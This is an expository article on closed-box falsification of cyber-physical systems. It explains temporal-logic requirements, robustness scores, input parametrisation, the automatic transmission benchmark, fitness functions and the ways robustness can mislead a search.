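# Closed-box search for failure-inducing inputs in cyber-physical systems

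## The problem: finding an input that breaks a safety requirement

Falsification is a method for testing software-controlled machines. An engineer states a requirement that every run of the machine must satisfy, and a program then searches in a simulator for an input that makes the machine violate it. The input might be a driver's use of the pedals over fifty seconds, or the angles at which an aircraft begins a recovery manoeuvre. Finding one such violation shows that the simulated design does not meet its requirement.

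*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a cyber-physical system as software coupled to a physical process over time. Cars, robots, aircraft and planetary rovers are all examples. Their failures build up over time, so a test case has to be a whole history of inputs. The safety requirement usually involves the machine's surroundings too. "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" is partly about pedestrians, so the system under test has to include the simulated surroundings as well as the car.

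In the closed-box setting (often called "black-box" in the literature), the search program can only pick an input, run the simulator and read the outputs. It has no access to equations, source code or gradients. Corso and colleagues also count a system as closed when its internals are available but too complicated to reason about. A neural network with billions of parameters therefore qualifies even when every weight is available.

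An input that violates the requirement, together with the run it produces, is a counterexample. Falsification means finding one.

### Why engineers search instead of proving

Unlike a search, which covers only the inputs it tried, a proof would cover every possible input. But proof is often out of reach, partly because of a theoretical limit. The standard mathematical model of a cyber-physical system is the hybrid automaton, which combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes, such as gears. No algorithm can determine for every hybrid automaton whether it ever enters a set of bad states, as noted in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011). The question is decidable for some narrower classes, and a proof may still be possible for any particular system.

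The practical obstacles probably matter more. Many large industrial systems have no model that a proof tool could work on, according to *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024). Companies do have a simulation model, because they build one before they build a prototype. Where a formal model exists, a proof has to account for every possible execution, which quickly gets hard as the system grows.

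### The automatic transmission

A small model of a car with an automatic gearbox appears in nearly every paper on the subject. It began as a demonstration from MathWorks, which makes the Simulink modelling environment. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proposed a slightly modified version as a standard benchmark. The car starts at rest. The search controls the throttle (from 0 to 100) and the brake (from 0 to 325 in the current version), and may apply both at once. It observes the car's speed, the engine's speed and the selected gear (one to four).

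The model has only 69 blocks, two of which integrate a continuous quantity, but it is still awkward for proof tools. Its six look-up tables multiply the number of cases to consider, and its gear logic switches on conditions that combine the car's state, the inputs and elapsed time. In 2015 Hoxha and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could verify their requirements for it.

The simplest requirement on this model, AT1, is that the speed always stays below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* for the yearly competition among falsification tools, but they give no unit. Hoxha and colleagues use miles per hour and Abbas and colleagues use kilometres per hour, and the search works the same way with either.

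The word "always" in AT1 is a formal operator. Engineers mostly write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what real-valued signals must do over time, or in its close relative, metric temporal logic. "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment in a time window, and "eventually" means that it holds at one or more moments in the window. Corso and colleagues' example of "always" is that two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Their example of "eventually" is that a vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

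The operators "always" and "eventually" can also be nested. A competition benchmark with a chain of five cars requires that, at every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars reaches 15 at some point within the following 30 seconds, so a single wide gap at the start is not enough.

If a vehicle must reach its goal "eventually", with no deadline, no finite run can show a violation, because the vehicle might still arrive later. If the deadline is 100 seconds, a single run that misses it is a counterexample. The competition uses only requirements with time bounds.

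### From a pedal movement to ten numbers

A throttle signal has a value at every instant, but a search program cannot directly choose infinitely many values. The program therefore usually chooses the signal's value at a few fixed times, called control points, and interpolates the rest.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through this for AT1, with the input format that the falsification tool Ψ-TaLiRo uses. A run lasts 50 seconds. The throttle gets seven evenly spaced control points, at 0, 8.3, 16.7 seconds and so on up to 50, and the brake gets three, at 0, 25 and 50. A candidate input is therefore a list of ten numbers, a point in the box

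[0, 100]⁷ × [0, 325]³.

The search now has ten dimensions. Trying only ten values for each number would still take ten billion simulations.

There are several ways to fill in the signal between control points. The crudest holds each value until the next point, which gives a staircase, or piecewise-constant, signal. Another connects the points with straight lines. The ten-number format above uses a smooth curve built from cubic pieces (pchip), which keeps the shape of the data and so does not overshoot the control points. Other formats don't use control points. Ramezani and colleagues also test square pulses and sine waves, where the search picks parameters such as the period, the delay, and the high and low levels.

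The length of the list varies between problems. The competition's F-16 benchmark has no time-varying input, so the search chooses only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. The five-car benchmark, in its fixed format, has 20 constant segments each for throttle and brake, for 40 numbers in total. A list can also combine starting conditions and signals. In a room-heating example in *S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, the search chooses the starting temperatures of ten rooms, plus four control points for one input signal.

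More control points allow more kinds of signal, but they also enlarge the search space, and optimisers perform worse in many dimensions. With too few, the format may be unable to express any signal that breaks the requirement, in which case no search can find one. Ramezani and colleagues describe the choice as often arbitrary, although it can determine whether a search succeeds. The competition deals with this by running two versions, one in which participants choose their own format within reason and one in which everyone uses a fixed piecewise-constant format.

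AT1 also shows how a format can waste effort. The requirement concerns only the first 20 seconds, and the last two throttle points, at about 41.7 and 50 seconds, are too late to affect that period, even through the smoothing. Two of the ten dimensions therefore have no effect on the outcome, and a closed-box search cannot inspect the model to discover this.

### The search loop

With the input reduced to a list of numbers, nearly all falsification tools run the same loop:

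1. The search method proposes a list of numbers, each within its allowed range.
2. An input generator turns the list into full signals by interpolation.
3. The simulator runs the system on those signals and returns the outputs over time.
4. A monitor compares the outputs with the requirement and computes a score.
5. If the score is negative, the run is a counterexample and the search stops. Otherwise the method uses the score to choose its next proposal.

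The score in step 4 guides the search. With only a pass or fail result, the method would be trying inputs blindly until it found a failure. Researchers use a score called robustness, which is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. Its absolute value grows with the margin. For AT1, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two inputs whose outcomes differ very little. In the first, the throttle is at 100 for the first three control points and at 0 from then on, with no braking. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, for a score of +0.42. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the window has closed by then, so the run satisfies AT1. In the second, the throttle stays at 100 throughout. The speed at 20 seconds is 120.2 and the score is −0.21, so this input is a counterexample. The difference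 arises entirely in the last 3.3 seconds of the window, when the throttle in the first run is already falling.

A human tester would think to floor the accelerator, but a program that draws ten numbers at random almost never produces that input, because several of the numbers must land near the top of their range while the brake values land near the bottom. In the competition results of Khandait and colleagues, random search found no counterexample to AT1 in any of ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

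The loop assumes that the same input always produces the same run, as Abbas and colleagues state explicitly. The automatic transmission satisfies this assumption. A simulator with random sensor faults does not, unless the search also controls the faults. If it doesn't control them, a counterexample might not fail when it is run again.

The search can also continue past the first counterexample to look for the worst run. Abbas and colleagues point out that looking for the worst run is useful even when the requirement has already been proved, because a very small positive score shows that the safety margin is thin. If the simulations run out first, their tool S-TaLiRo returns the lowest-scoring run found.

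### Why there is no slope to follow

Closed-box falsification can't minimise the score in the usual way, by computing the gradient and stepping downhill, because nobody can write the score as a formula in the ten numbers. The score comes from a simulator that steps through differential equations, table look-ups and gear changes, so the only way to get it is to run a simulation.

A program could estimate the slope by nudging each number in turn and running the simulator again. On AT1 that would take ten extra simulations per step, and the estimate might not be very useful. The score has kinks because it takes minimum and maximum values over time, and a tiny change in throttle can trigger a gear shift. The slope is exactly zero in the directions of the two late throttle points.

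Closed-box methods can use only scores to guide the search, while methods with access to the system's internals can do more. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, use a hybrid automaton of the system to perform gradient descent on the input signal, which lowers the score locally. They combine this with simulated annealing, a randomised method, to move between regions. Their approach requires the automaton, which many engineers with a large Simulink model don't have.

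### Counting simulations

Researchers compare search methods by the number of simulations each needs to find a counterexample, mainly because simulation is usually the slowest part of the search. Khandait and colleagues mention industrial models that take hours per run. At one hour each, the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations would take about two months.

The second reason is fairness. Competition teams run their tools on their own computers, with different hardware and versions of the simulation software, so their clock times would depend as much on the machines as on the methods.

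Because most methods involve chance, the organisers run each tool ten times on each requirement. They report the falsification rate, meaning how many of the ten runs found a counterexample, and the mean and median number of simulations. The mean and median leave out runs that found no counterexample, so a method that succeeds quickly in only one run can still show a low mean. These averages therefore need to be read alongside the falsification rate.

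The count also excludes the computing a method does between simulations, which is considerable for some methods. This hardly matters for a model that takes hours to run. But the automatic transmission benchmark, which stands in for slower systems, runs quickly, so a tool that needs fifty fewer simulations of it may not save any time.

### Two neighbouring questions

Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from two other tasks that use the same simulators: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Unlike falsification, both tasks need a model of how probable each input is in the real world.

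For the transmission, such a model would describe how people actually drive. Falsification accepts any throttle and brake signals within the ranges, including those from a driver pressing both pedals hard at once. The most likely failure would be the input that breaks AT1 and is closest to what real drivers produce. The failure probability would be the chance that an ordinary trip breaks the limit, and one counterexample gives almost no information about it. When failures are rare, plain sampling takes a huge number of runs to find any, so researchers use importance sampling, which generates dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and then corrects the estimate. Certification tends to need the probability, while falsification is more useful earlier, when a designer wants to know what can go wrong.

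### Where the method came from

Using search algorithms to find inputs that make a controller fail goes back at least to the 1990s. Waeselynck, Thevenod-Fosse and Abdellatif-Kaddour, in *Simulated Annealing Applied to Test Generation*, cite work from 1995 on adaptive testing of intelligent controllers. As far as Hoxha and colleagues know, the automatic transmission first appeared as a test case in a 2003 article on genetic algorithms by Zhao, Krogh and Hubbard.

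In the same year, *Property-Oriented Testing based on Simulated Annealing*, by Abdellatif-Kaddour, Thévenod-Fosse and Waeselynck in Toulouse, applied simulated annealing to testing the control program of a steam boiler. They connected the program to a simulated boiler and used the search to choose which of ten pumps and sensors would fail, and when. The boiler explodes if its water level stays outside the safe limits for more than five seconds. Knowing only whether the boiler had exploded could not guide the search, so they wrote a graded score by hand, which also rewarded faults likely to mislead the program about the boiler's state. Basic simulated annealing did worse than random sampling.

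That cost function worked for only one boiler. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) computed the score from the temporal-logic formula, so an engineer had to write only the requirement and not a new cost function each time. The score guided a random walk through the inputs, which found violations more consistently than uniform random sampling did.

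Software soon followed. In 2011, the Matlab toolbox S-TaLiRo packaged the approach for arbitrary Simulink models. *Breach, A Toolbox for Verification and Parameter Synthesis of Hybrid Systems* (Donzé, 2010) introduced a toolbox with a somewhat different initial aim, to study how large sets of simulated runs respond to changes in a system's parameters. Annapureddy and colleagues remarked at the time that Breach could not yet falsify requirements on arbitrary Simulink models. According to its page at the French laboratory Verimag, it now can, with a choice of optimisers, and it also works with other simulators.

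Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python successor to S-TaLiRo. Researchers still use it with the older search methods. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used it to run simulated annealing in its experiments. Ψ-TaLiRo was also one of eight tools in the 2026 competition. Some of the others search with annealing or evolution strategies, one trains a reinforcement-learning agent to produce the inputs, and a newcomer uses a large language model to suggest the next input.

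## Scoring how close a run comes to a violation

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to a violation. On AT1, a car that idles for fifty seconds gets the same pass as the one that reached a speed of 119.6 and almost broke the requirement.

Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), raise the same objection to any yes/no check of an inequality x ≤ c, since the check treats a value just above c like one far above it. They add that a narrow pass or fail often means little, because simulations contain numerical error and engineers often have to guess or estimate the constants in their models and requirements.

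A graded score shows whether a run meets a requirement and by what margin. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) describe *RTAMT*, a software library that computes such scores, and give the example of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run peaks just under the limit and scores +0.048, while another exceeds it and scores −0.198. A search can use these scores to rank the passing runs and try more inputs near the lowest-scoring one. This helps only if the score falls as the inputs get closer to causing a failure, and for some requirements it stays flat.

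### The rules for robustness

The robustness score builds on ordinary logic, with "true" written as +1 and "false" as −1. "Not" flips the sign. "A and B" is the minimum of the two values, since a single −1 makes the whole statement false, and "A or B" is the maximum. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in its time window, so it takes the minimum over that window. "Eventually" is an "or" over every moment in its window, so it takes the maximum.

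The change comes at the bottom of the formula, where it compares a signal with a number. There, Donzé and Maler replace the +1 or −1 with the margin of the comparison. All the rules above it stay as they were:

| Part of the requirement | Its score at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| x < c | c − x(t) |
| not A | −(score of A at t) |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
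| always A, from a to b seconds ahead | the lowest score of A between t + a and t + b |
| eventually A, from a to b seconds ahead | the highest score of A between t + a and t + b |

A run's score is the score of the whole formula at time 0. To compute it, a monitor calculates the margin of each comparison at every moment, then combines the margins operator by operator, from the innermost outward.

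"If A then B" has no row of its own, because it follows from the others. The statement is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as "not A, or B". Its score is therefore

max(−score of A, score of B).

This is negative only when A's score is positive and B's is negative, which is the only case that breaks the rule.

STL has one more operator, "until", for requirements such as "the brake stays on until the car has stopped". For each moment in the window, the monitor takes the smaller of the score of "stopped" at that moment and the lowest score of "brake on" up to then. The requirement's score is the highest of these values.

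### Two requirements in numbers

For AT1, the innermost comparison is "speed below 120", with margin 120 − v(t). "Always" takes the lowest margin in the first 20 seconds, which occurs when the car is fastest, so the score is 120 minus the peak speed. The two runs in the previous section peaked at 119.6 and 120.2, so they scored about +0.4 and −0.2. Both peaked at the very end of the window, so the speed at that instant alone determines each score.

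Requirement AT6a has more structure. In the notation of Khandait and colleagues it reads

(□[0,30] ω < 3000) → (□[0,4] v < 35),

where □ means "always", ω is the engine speed in revolutions per minute and v is the car's speed. If the engine stays below 3000 for 30 seconds, then the car must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The rules give the "if" part a score of 3000 minus the peak engine speed, and the "then" part a score of 35 minus the peak speed in the first 4 seconds. The signal values in this table are invented, purely to show the arithmetic:

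| Run (illustrative) | Peak ω, 0–30 s | Peak v, 0–4 s | "If" part | "Then" part | Score of AT6a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle start | 2600 | 28 | +400 | +7 | max(−400, +7) = +7 |
| Quick start, low revs | 2900 | 36 | +100 | −1 | max(−100, −1) = −1 |
| Hard acceleration | 4500 | 40 | −1500 | −5 | max(+1500, −5) = +1500 |

Only the quick start with low revs is a counterexample. The hard acceleration goes well past 35, but its engine speed also exceeds 3000, so the limit on the car's speed never applies. A run that exceeds 35 in the first four seconds is a counterexample only if its engine speed stays low for the full 30 seconds. A single burst above 3000 at second 29 would make the run satisfy the requirement. The last column mixes revolutions per minute with units of road speed, which causes trouble for a search.

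When temporal operators sit inside each other, minimum and maximum alternate. The five-car requirement mentioned earlier, that within every 30 seconds the last gap must at some point reach 15, has the score

min over t in [0, 70] of ( max over t′ in [t, t + 30] of ( gap(t′) − 15 ) ).

The inner part finds the widest gap in each 30-second stretch, and the outer part picks the stretch where that widest gap is smallest. If the gap never got above 12 between seconds 40 and 70, the score would be −3 or lower, however wide the gap was at other times.

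### What the size of the score guarantees

The sign of the score gives the verdict, and its size gives a margin within which the verdict cannot change. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) established this for metric temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They measure the distance between two signals as the largest difference between them at any moment. If a run has a nonzero score r, every signal less than |r| away from its output trace gets the same verdict.

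If every margin at the bottom of the formula moves by less than r, so does the final score, because taking minimums or maximums and flipping signs cannot make the largest change any bigger. The score therefore cannot cross zero. On AT1, the run that scored +0.42 has a tube of 0.42 units of speed. The requirement has the same amount of slack, so an engineer could tighten the limit to 119.6 and this run would still pass.

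Fainekos and Pappas prove only a lower bound on the distance to a violation, so the true distance may be larger. In their example, a signal sits at 0, and the requirement is that at every moment it lies between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 to break the requirement. But the rules score each range separately, and the margin is 1 in both, so they return 1.

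A more extreme case is the requirement that a signal be "at least 0, or at most 0". No signal can violate it, yet a signal at 0 scores 0. This gap between the score and the distance to a violation comes from "or" and "eventually". If a requirement uses only comparisons, "and" and "always", as AT1 does, a passing run's score is exactly its distance to a violation.

A score of exactly zero means the signal is on the boundary, which the formula may or may not count as a pass. Abbas and colleagues note that a simulator only approximates the true trajectory, so scores within some band around zero are also inconclusive, and the width of that band is often unknown. The AT1 counterexample, at −0.21, is close enough to zero to be worth checking. An engineer who wants to be sure could continue the search until it finds a clearer violation.

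The tube also allows only changes in value, not in timing. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must rise above zero at some point in a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike, and one rises only just before the deadline. All three reach the same height, so they get the same score, even though a slight delay would make the last one miss the deadline. They therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later the threshold crossings could come without changing the verdict. They also combine it with the value-based score. Falsification tools mostly use the value-based score.

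### How far the input must move

The score is computed from the output signal, but a falsification program can choose only the input. A small score therefore doesn't imply that a small change of input will cause a violation.

The two AT1 runs illustrate this. Their scores differ by only 0.63, but four of the seven throttle points differ by the full range, from 0 to 100. The opposite can happen in other systems, where a slight change in the throttle may trigger a different gear change and change the output a lot. A run whose score is far from a violation may therefore have nearly the same input as a counterexample.

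A guarantee about inputs also requires a bound on how much the output can differ between nearby inputs. Fainekos and Pappas state that if all inputs near the tested one produce outputs within δ of the tested output, and the score is greater than δ, then all those inputs are safe, so one simulation covers a whole region. But a bound like δ comes from analysing the system's equations, as researchers have done for linear systems. Closed-box testing has no access to those equations, so a positive score covers only the simulated input.

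Requirements that mention the input are an exception. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a rule that whenever the request signal reaches 3, the grant signal must reach 3 within five seconds. If the request, which is an input, never gets above 2, the rule never applies. Changing the request by less than 1 can't make it apply, whatever the system does, so the score of +1 is a margin on the input in this case.

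Once a request reaches 3, that margin disappears, because even a tiny change in the request could produce a completely different grant signal. Yamaguchi and colleagues also show a violation that scores −1 because the smallest change that would remove it is lowering the request by 1. If the request is held fixed, the system falls short by 2. Their library can report the two quantities separately, using a variant of STL that marks each variable as an input or an output.

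### Hand-made scores for vehicles and aircraft

Robustness is one example of a fitness function, which is the number the search minimises. People who test cars and aircraft often write a fitness function directly, without a temporal-logic formula. According to Corso and colleagues, the most common choice is miss distance, the distance between two vehicles at their closest approach.

Another score is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It estimates how soon they would meet if neither changed speed. The search minimises its lowest value during the run. Time to collision can rank runs very differently from miss distance. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has a small miss distance but no finite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing. A car 50 metres from a wall and approaching it at 30 metres per second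 is much farther away, but its time to collision is only 1.7 seconds.

For lane keeping, a natural score is the greatest distance between the middle of the car and the middle of the lane during a run. A search would maximise this distance, or minimise its negative. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, the car touches the line at an offset of 0.85 metres (ignoring the car's angle to the lane).

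For some failures, there is no obvious way to measure how close a run came. For a control system that never settles, Corso and colleagues list candidate measures such as Lyapunov-like functions, which resemble stored energy that should shrink as the system settles. Engineers may also reward inputs they expect to cause trouble in a specific model, such as heavy throttle.

### When the sign agrees with the requirement

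Corso and colleagues say that a fitness function should have a threshold ε such that its value is at or above ε exactly when the run satisfies the requirement. Subtracting ε from that value then gives a number that is negative for a violation and zero or positive otherwise.

Many hand-made functions meet the condition because they equal the robustness of a requirement. One competition benchmark requires all four gaps in the chain of five cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Its robustness is the smallest gap minus 7.5, which is a miss distance minus a threshold. For the requirement that an F-16 stays above the ground, the robustness is the lowest altitude. The lane offset also works if the requirement is that the car stays in its lane, since the robustness is then 0.85 minus the greatest offset.

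If the requirement is only "distance greater than 0", the score never goes below zero, even in a crash, because the distance between two vehicles can't be negative. The loop described earlier stops only at a negative score, so it would not stop when it found a collision. A small positive threshold fixes this by making the score negative in a crash.

No threshold will help if the function measures the wrong quantity. The aircraft requirement of Corso and colleagues forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If one aircraft passes 400 feet directly above another, the encounter is safe because the vertical separation exceeds 100 feet. If they pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, they violate the requirement, even though the straight-line distance is larger, at about 453 feet. Any limit on straight-line distance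 that catches the violation therefore also flags the safe pass. The robustness rules separate the two cases correctly by taking the larger of (horizontal − 500) and (vertical − 100) at each moment, which gives +300 at the safe crossing and −50 at the violation.

Time to collision has a similar problem when the requirement is that no crash occurs. A run in which it drops to half a second and then recovers through hard braking still meets the requirement. A search that stops at, say, one second will therefore return near misses along with crashes. Sometimes the tester wants near misses. Corso and colleagues describe work that looks for situations where a collision is imminent, since those may be easier to find than collisions.

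A scoring function can guide the search well even if its sign doesn't correctly indicate whether a run violates the requirement, as long as a separate check does. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) takes this approach for a simulated tractor-trailer. It guides the search with a hand-made cost function based on reaching a goal, and confirms each failure by checking the trace against the STL requirement. This check takes almost no extra computation because the simulation has already produced the trace.

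### Extra terms for likely failures and legal inputs

A search that only minimises robustness has no preference between an ordinary situation and a bizarre one. If the tester has a model p(x) of how probable each input x is, the fitness function can include it. Corso and colleagues give two ways of doing so, with c(x) as the original safety score. One changes the score only after a failure:

c′(x) = c(x) if the run is safe, and −p(x) if it fails.

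The search first looks for any failure and then, among failures, for more probable ones. With a threshold of zero or above, the sign still works. The other way adds the probability everywhere, with a weight λ chosen by the user:

c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x).

Corso and colleagues suggest that subtracting λ times a run's probability density from its safety score, c(x), may make the search objective easier to optimise. However, the combined score can be negative even when the run is safe. For example, if a run had a safety score of 0.4 and a probability density of 0.5, its combined score would be −0.1 when λ is 1. The tool therefore has to check c(x) separately before it reports a counterexample. A related method, adaptive stress testing, rewards the log probability of each disturbance as the run unfolds and penalises runs that end without a failure.

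A counterexample may be useless if it depends on inputs the system isn't supposed to receive, such as a driver pressing the throttle and the brake hard together. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, measured how often this happens. They ran the Breach tool 30 times on the automatic transmission with a limit of 120 over 30 seconds, and it found a counterexample every time. Only one of the 30 counterexamples obeyed a mild rule that the throttle is at most 20 or the brake is at most 50 at every moment.

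The obvious remedy is to throw illegal inputs away, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this works poorly when the legal region has a complicated shape, since the search gets no hint about how to return to it. Their simplest alternative uses the implication rule. They replace the requirement with "if the input is legal, then the requirement holds", which has the score

max(−score of the input rule, score of the requirement).

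The combined score is negative only for a legal input that causes a violation. If throttle and brake reach 60 and 90 together, the input rule scores −40, so the combined score is at least +40 even if the car is far over the speed limit. The weakness is that the score does not guide the search to legal inputs first. If the requirement has a margin of 60 with the same illegal pedal inputs, the combined score is 60, and the search will try to raise the speed while leaving the pedals as they are.

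The other approach of Zhang and colleagues gives legality strict priority. They scale the violation of the input rule to between 0 and 1, multiply by 9, round up, and multiply by 10, so any illegal input scores at least 10. The requirement's robustness, scaled in the same way, adds at most 9. Every legal input therefore scores lower than every illegal one, provided the scaling, which they estimate from a small sample of inputs, is right. The total is 0 when a legal input breaks the requirement and is never negative, so a tool using this function has to stop at 0 rather than at a negative number. A variant skips the simulation for illegal inputs, since the pedal inputs can be checked without it.

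Neither approach is always better. With the mild pedal rule and the limit of 120, the implication found legal counterexamples in 26 of 30 runs, the strict ordering in 19, and the variant that skips simulations in 15. Zhang and colleagues also tested the requirement that the speed must not stay between 50 and 60 from second 10 to second 30, with a rule that one pedal value must be more than three times the other. The implication then succeeded in 9 of 30 runs and the strict ordering in 28. Zhang and colleagues judge the strict ordering somewhat better on average. In most cases all the methods succeeded less often than the unconstrained search, as one would expect given that most of its counterexamples were illegal.

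## Where the score misleads the search, and the repairs

The sign of a robustness score correctly separates passing runs from failing ones. A search also relies on differences in score between passing runs, which are less dependable. The score can stay the same while the inputs get closer to a failure, or it can reflect a part of the requirement that will never fail.

### Plateaus

Competition requirements AT51 to AT54 concern the selected gear. In the notation of Khandait and colleagues, AT51 reads

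□[0,30]((¬g₁ ∧ ◦g₁) → ◦□[0,2.5] g₁),

where g₁ means that first gear is engaged, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ◦ means "at some moment 0.001 to 0.1 seconds from now". Whenever the gearbox shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. The other three requirements are the same for gears two to four.

A gear is either engaged or not, so there is no margin to measure. A run in which the gearbox leaves first gear after 2.6 seconds gets the same score as one in which it stays there for 20 seconds, although the first run almost broke the requirement. ATheNA, a competition tool that mixes robustness with hand-made scores, used a robustness weight of zero on AT51 and AT54.

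A flat score does little harm if failures are common. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024), plain random search found counterexamples to all four gear requirements in ten out of ten runs, with up to 10,000 simulations per run.

It matters much more when a failure needs several unusual events in a row. Another of their requirements forbids the car from exceeding 50 in the first ten seconds, dropping to first gear in the next ten, and reaching fourth gear in the ten after that. Its score is the largest of three numbers:

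- 50 minus the peak speed in the first window
- the lowest gear in the second window minus 2
- 3 minus the highest gear in the third window

Once the peak speed passes 51, the score can only be 2, 1, 0 or −1, so most small changes to the pedals don't affect it.

Ernst and Fejlek report that the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) almost always stops immediately on requirements like this. CMA-ES samples a group of inputs and moves towards the lowest-scoring ones, so it has no basis for choosing a direction when they all score the same. It found no counterexample to the three-window requirement in ten runs of 2,500 simulations. A simple hill climber, which changes one input at random and keeps the change if the score falls or stays equal, found a counterexample in six of ten runs. Keeping changes that left the score equal probably helped, because it let the search drift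 across the plateau.

### When one signal hides another

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use a rule that the car's speed must be above 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment its score is

max(4000 − engine speed, speed − 20),

and the score of the run is the lowest of these values over 30 seconds.

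Suppose the engine is at 2500 rpm and the car's speed is 30. The two margins are 1500 and 10, and the score is the larger one, 1500. If the car slows to 21, its margin shrinks to 1, but the score is still 1500. At a speed of 30, the car's margin affects the score only when the engine is above 3990 rpm. If the engineer measures the engine in revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000 and the engine has to be above 239,990, which is a sixth of an rpm below the limit. This scale problem makes the search harder even though the requirement is the same.

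"And" has the same problem in reverse, because its score is the smaller margin. For example, a requirement might be that vehicle speed stays below 135 and engine speed below 4780 rpm. At a vehicle speed of 60 and an engine speed of 3000 rpm, the margins are 75 and 1780. The score is therefore 75, and changes in engine speed don't affect it unless the engine exceeds 4705 rpm.

The obvious repair is to normalise the margins by dividing each one by the range of its signal. If the engine can reach 5000 rpm and the car a speed of 150, the margins of 1500 and 10 in the first example become 0.3 and 0.067. The car's speed then starts to matter at about 3670 rpm instead of 3990. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so the verdict stays correct. But the engineer needs to know the ranges, and in a closed-box setting usually has to estimate them from sample runs.

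Even with known ranges, normalising can make the search worse. The developers of ForeSee, a falsification tool described below, took the requirement with limits 135 and 4780, scaled the car's speed and its limit by various powers of ten, and ran the Breach tool on each version. Breach never found a counterexample when the speed was multiplied by 100, which puts both signals in the thousands. It almost always found one when the speed was divided by 100, which makes the mismatch in scale much worse.

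The arithmetic suggests why. At a speed of 60 and 3000 rpm, multiplying by 100 turns the speed margin into 7500, so the minimum is the engine's margin of 1780 and the search favors inputs that raise the engine speed. Dividing by 100 gives a speed margin of 0.75, so the search favors inputs that raise the car's speed, which was apparently the easier way to a failure. Having the right signal in the score helped, but nobody knows which signal that is before searching.

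### When only the worst part counts

A minimum keeps only the smallest value, even when all the values have the same units. On AT1, a car that reaches 110 for an instant and one that holds 110 for ten seconds both score 10.

The same thing happens between clauses, the separate conditions that a requirement joins with "and". Ernst and Fejlek tested a requirement that forbids the engine from exceeding 4770 rpm and then dropping to 1000 rpm or below within a second. CMA-ES found a counterexample from 12 of 50 random starting points. They then added a clause about the car's speed. The old counterexample still broke the combined requirement, but CMA-ES now found a counterexample in 0 of 50 attempts. The new clause changed the score, and the search no longer followed the engine speed. The scale problem probably contributed, since one clause is in rpm and the other is in units of road speed.

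Several repairs replace the minimum with a formula that uses all the values. Lidén Eddeland (2022), in *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, implemented one called additive semantics. It works with valued Booleans, which are pairs of a true-or-false verdict and a positive number for its strength. The rules for "A and B", with strengths a and b, are:

- If both are true, the result is true with strength 1/(1/a + 1/b).
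- If only one is false, the result is false with the strength of the false one.
- If both are false, the result is false with strength a + b.

"Or" mirrors these rules, so joining two true statements of strengths a and b gives a strength of a + b. "Always" applies "and" across all points in time, so a car that holds 110 for ten seconds now gets a lower score than one that reaches it only briefly.

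Another repair keeps the minimum but smooths it. For values a₁ to aₙ, the smooth minimum is

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ)).

A large k brings the result close to the true minimum, and a small k gives the other values more influence. The example below compares the formulas on two invented runs of a requirement with three clauses. The second run is much closer to breaking the third clause.

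| Way of combining the clauses | Margins 3, 12, 20 | Margins 3, 12, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | 3 | 3 |
| Additive semantics | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 1 | 3.00 | 2.69 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 0.1 | −1.63 | −5.38 |

The last row has the wrong sign, because all three clauses hold in both runs. The smooth minimum can be too low by up to ln(n)/k, so a tool that uses it has to check the exact score before reporting a counterexample. Smoothing helps most with methods that follow gradients, and a closed-box search doesn't have gradients.

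Additive semantics always gives the right verdict, but its strength value is no longer a guaranteed margin. For example, two alternatives with margins 3 and 12 get a combined strength of 15, although moving the signals by 12 could make both false.

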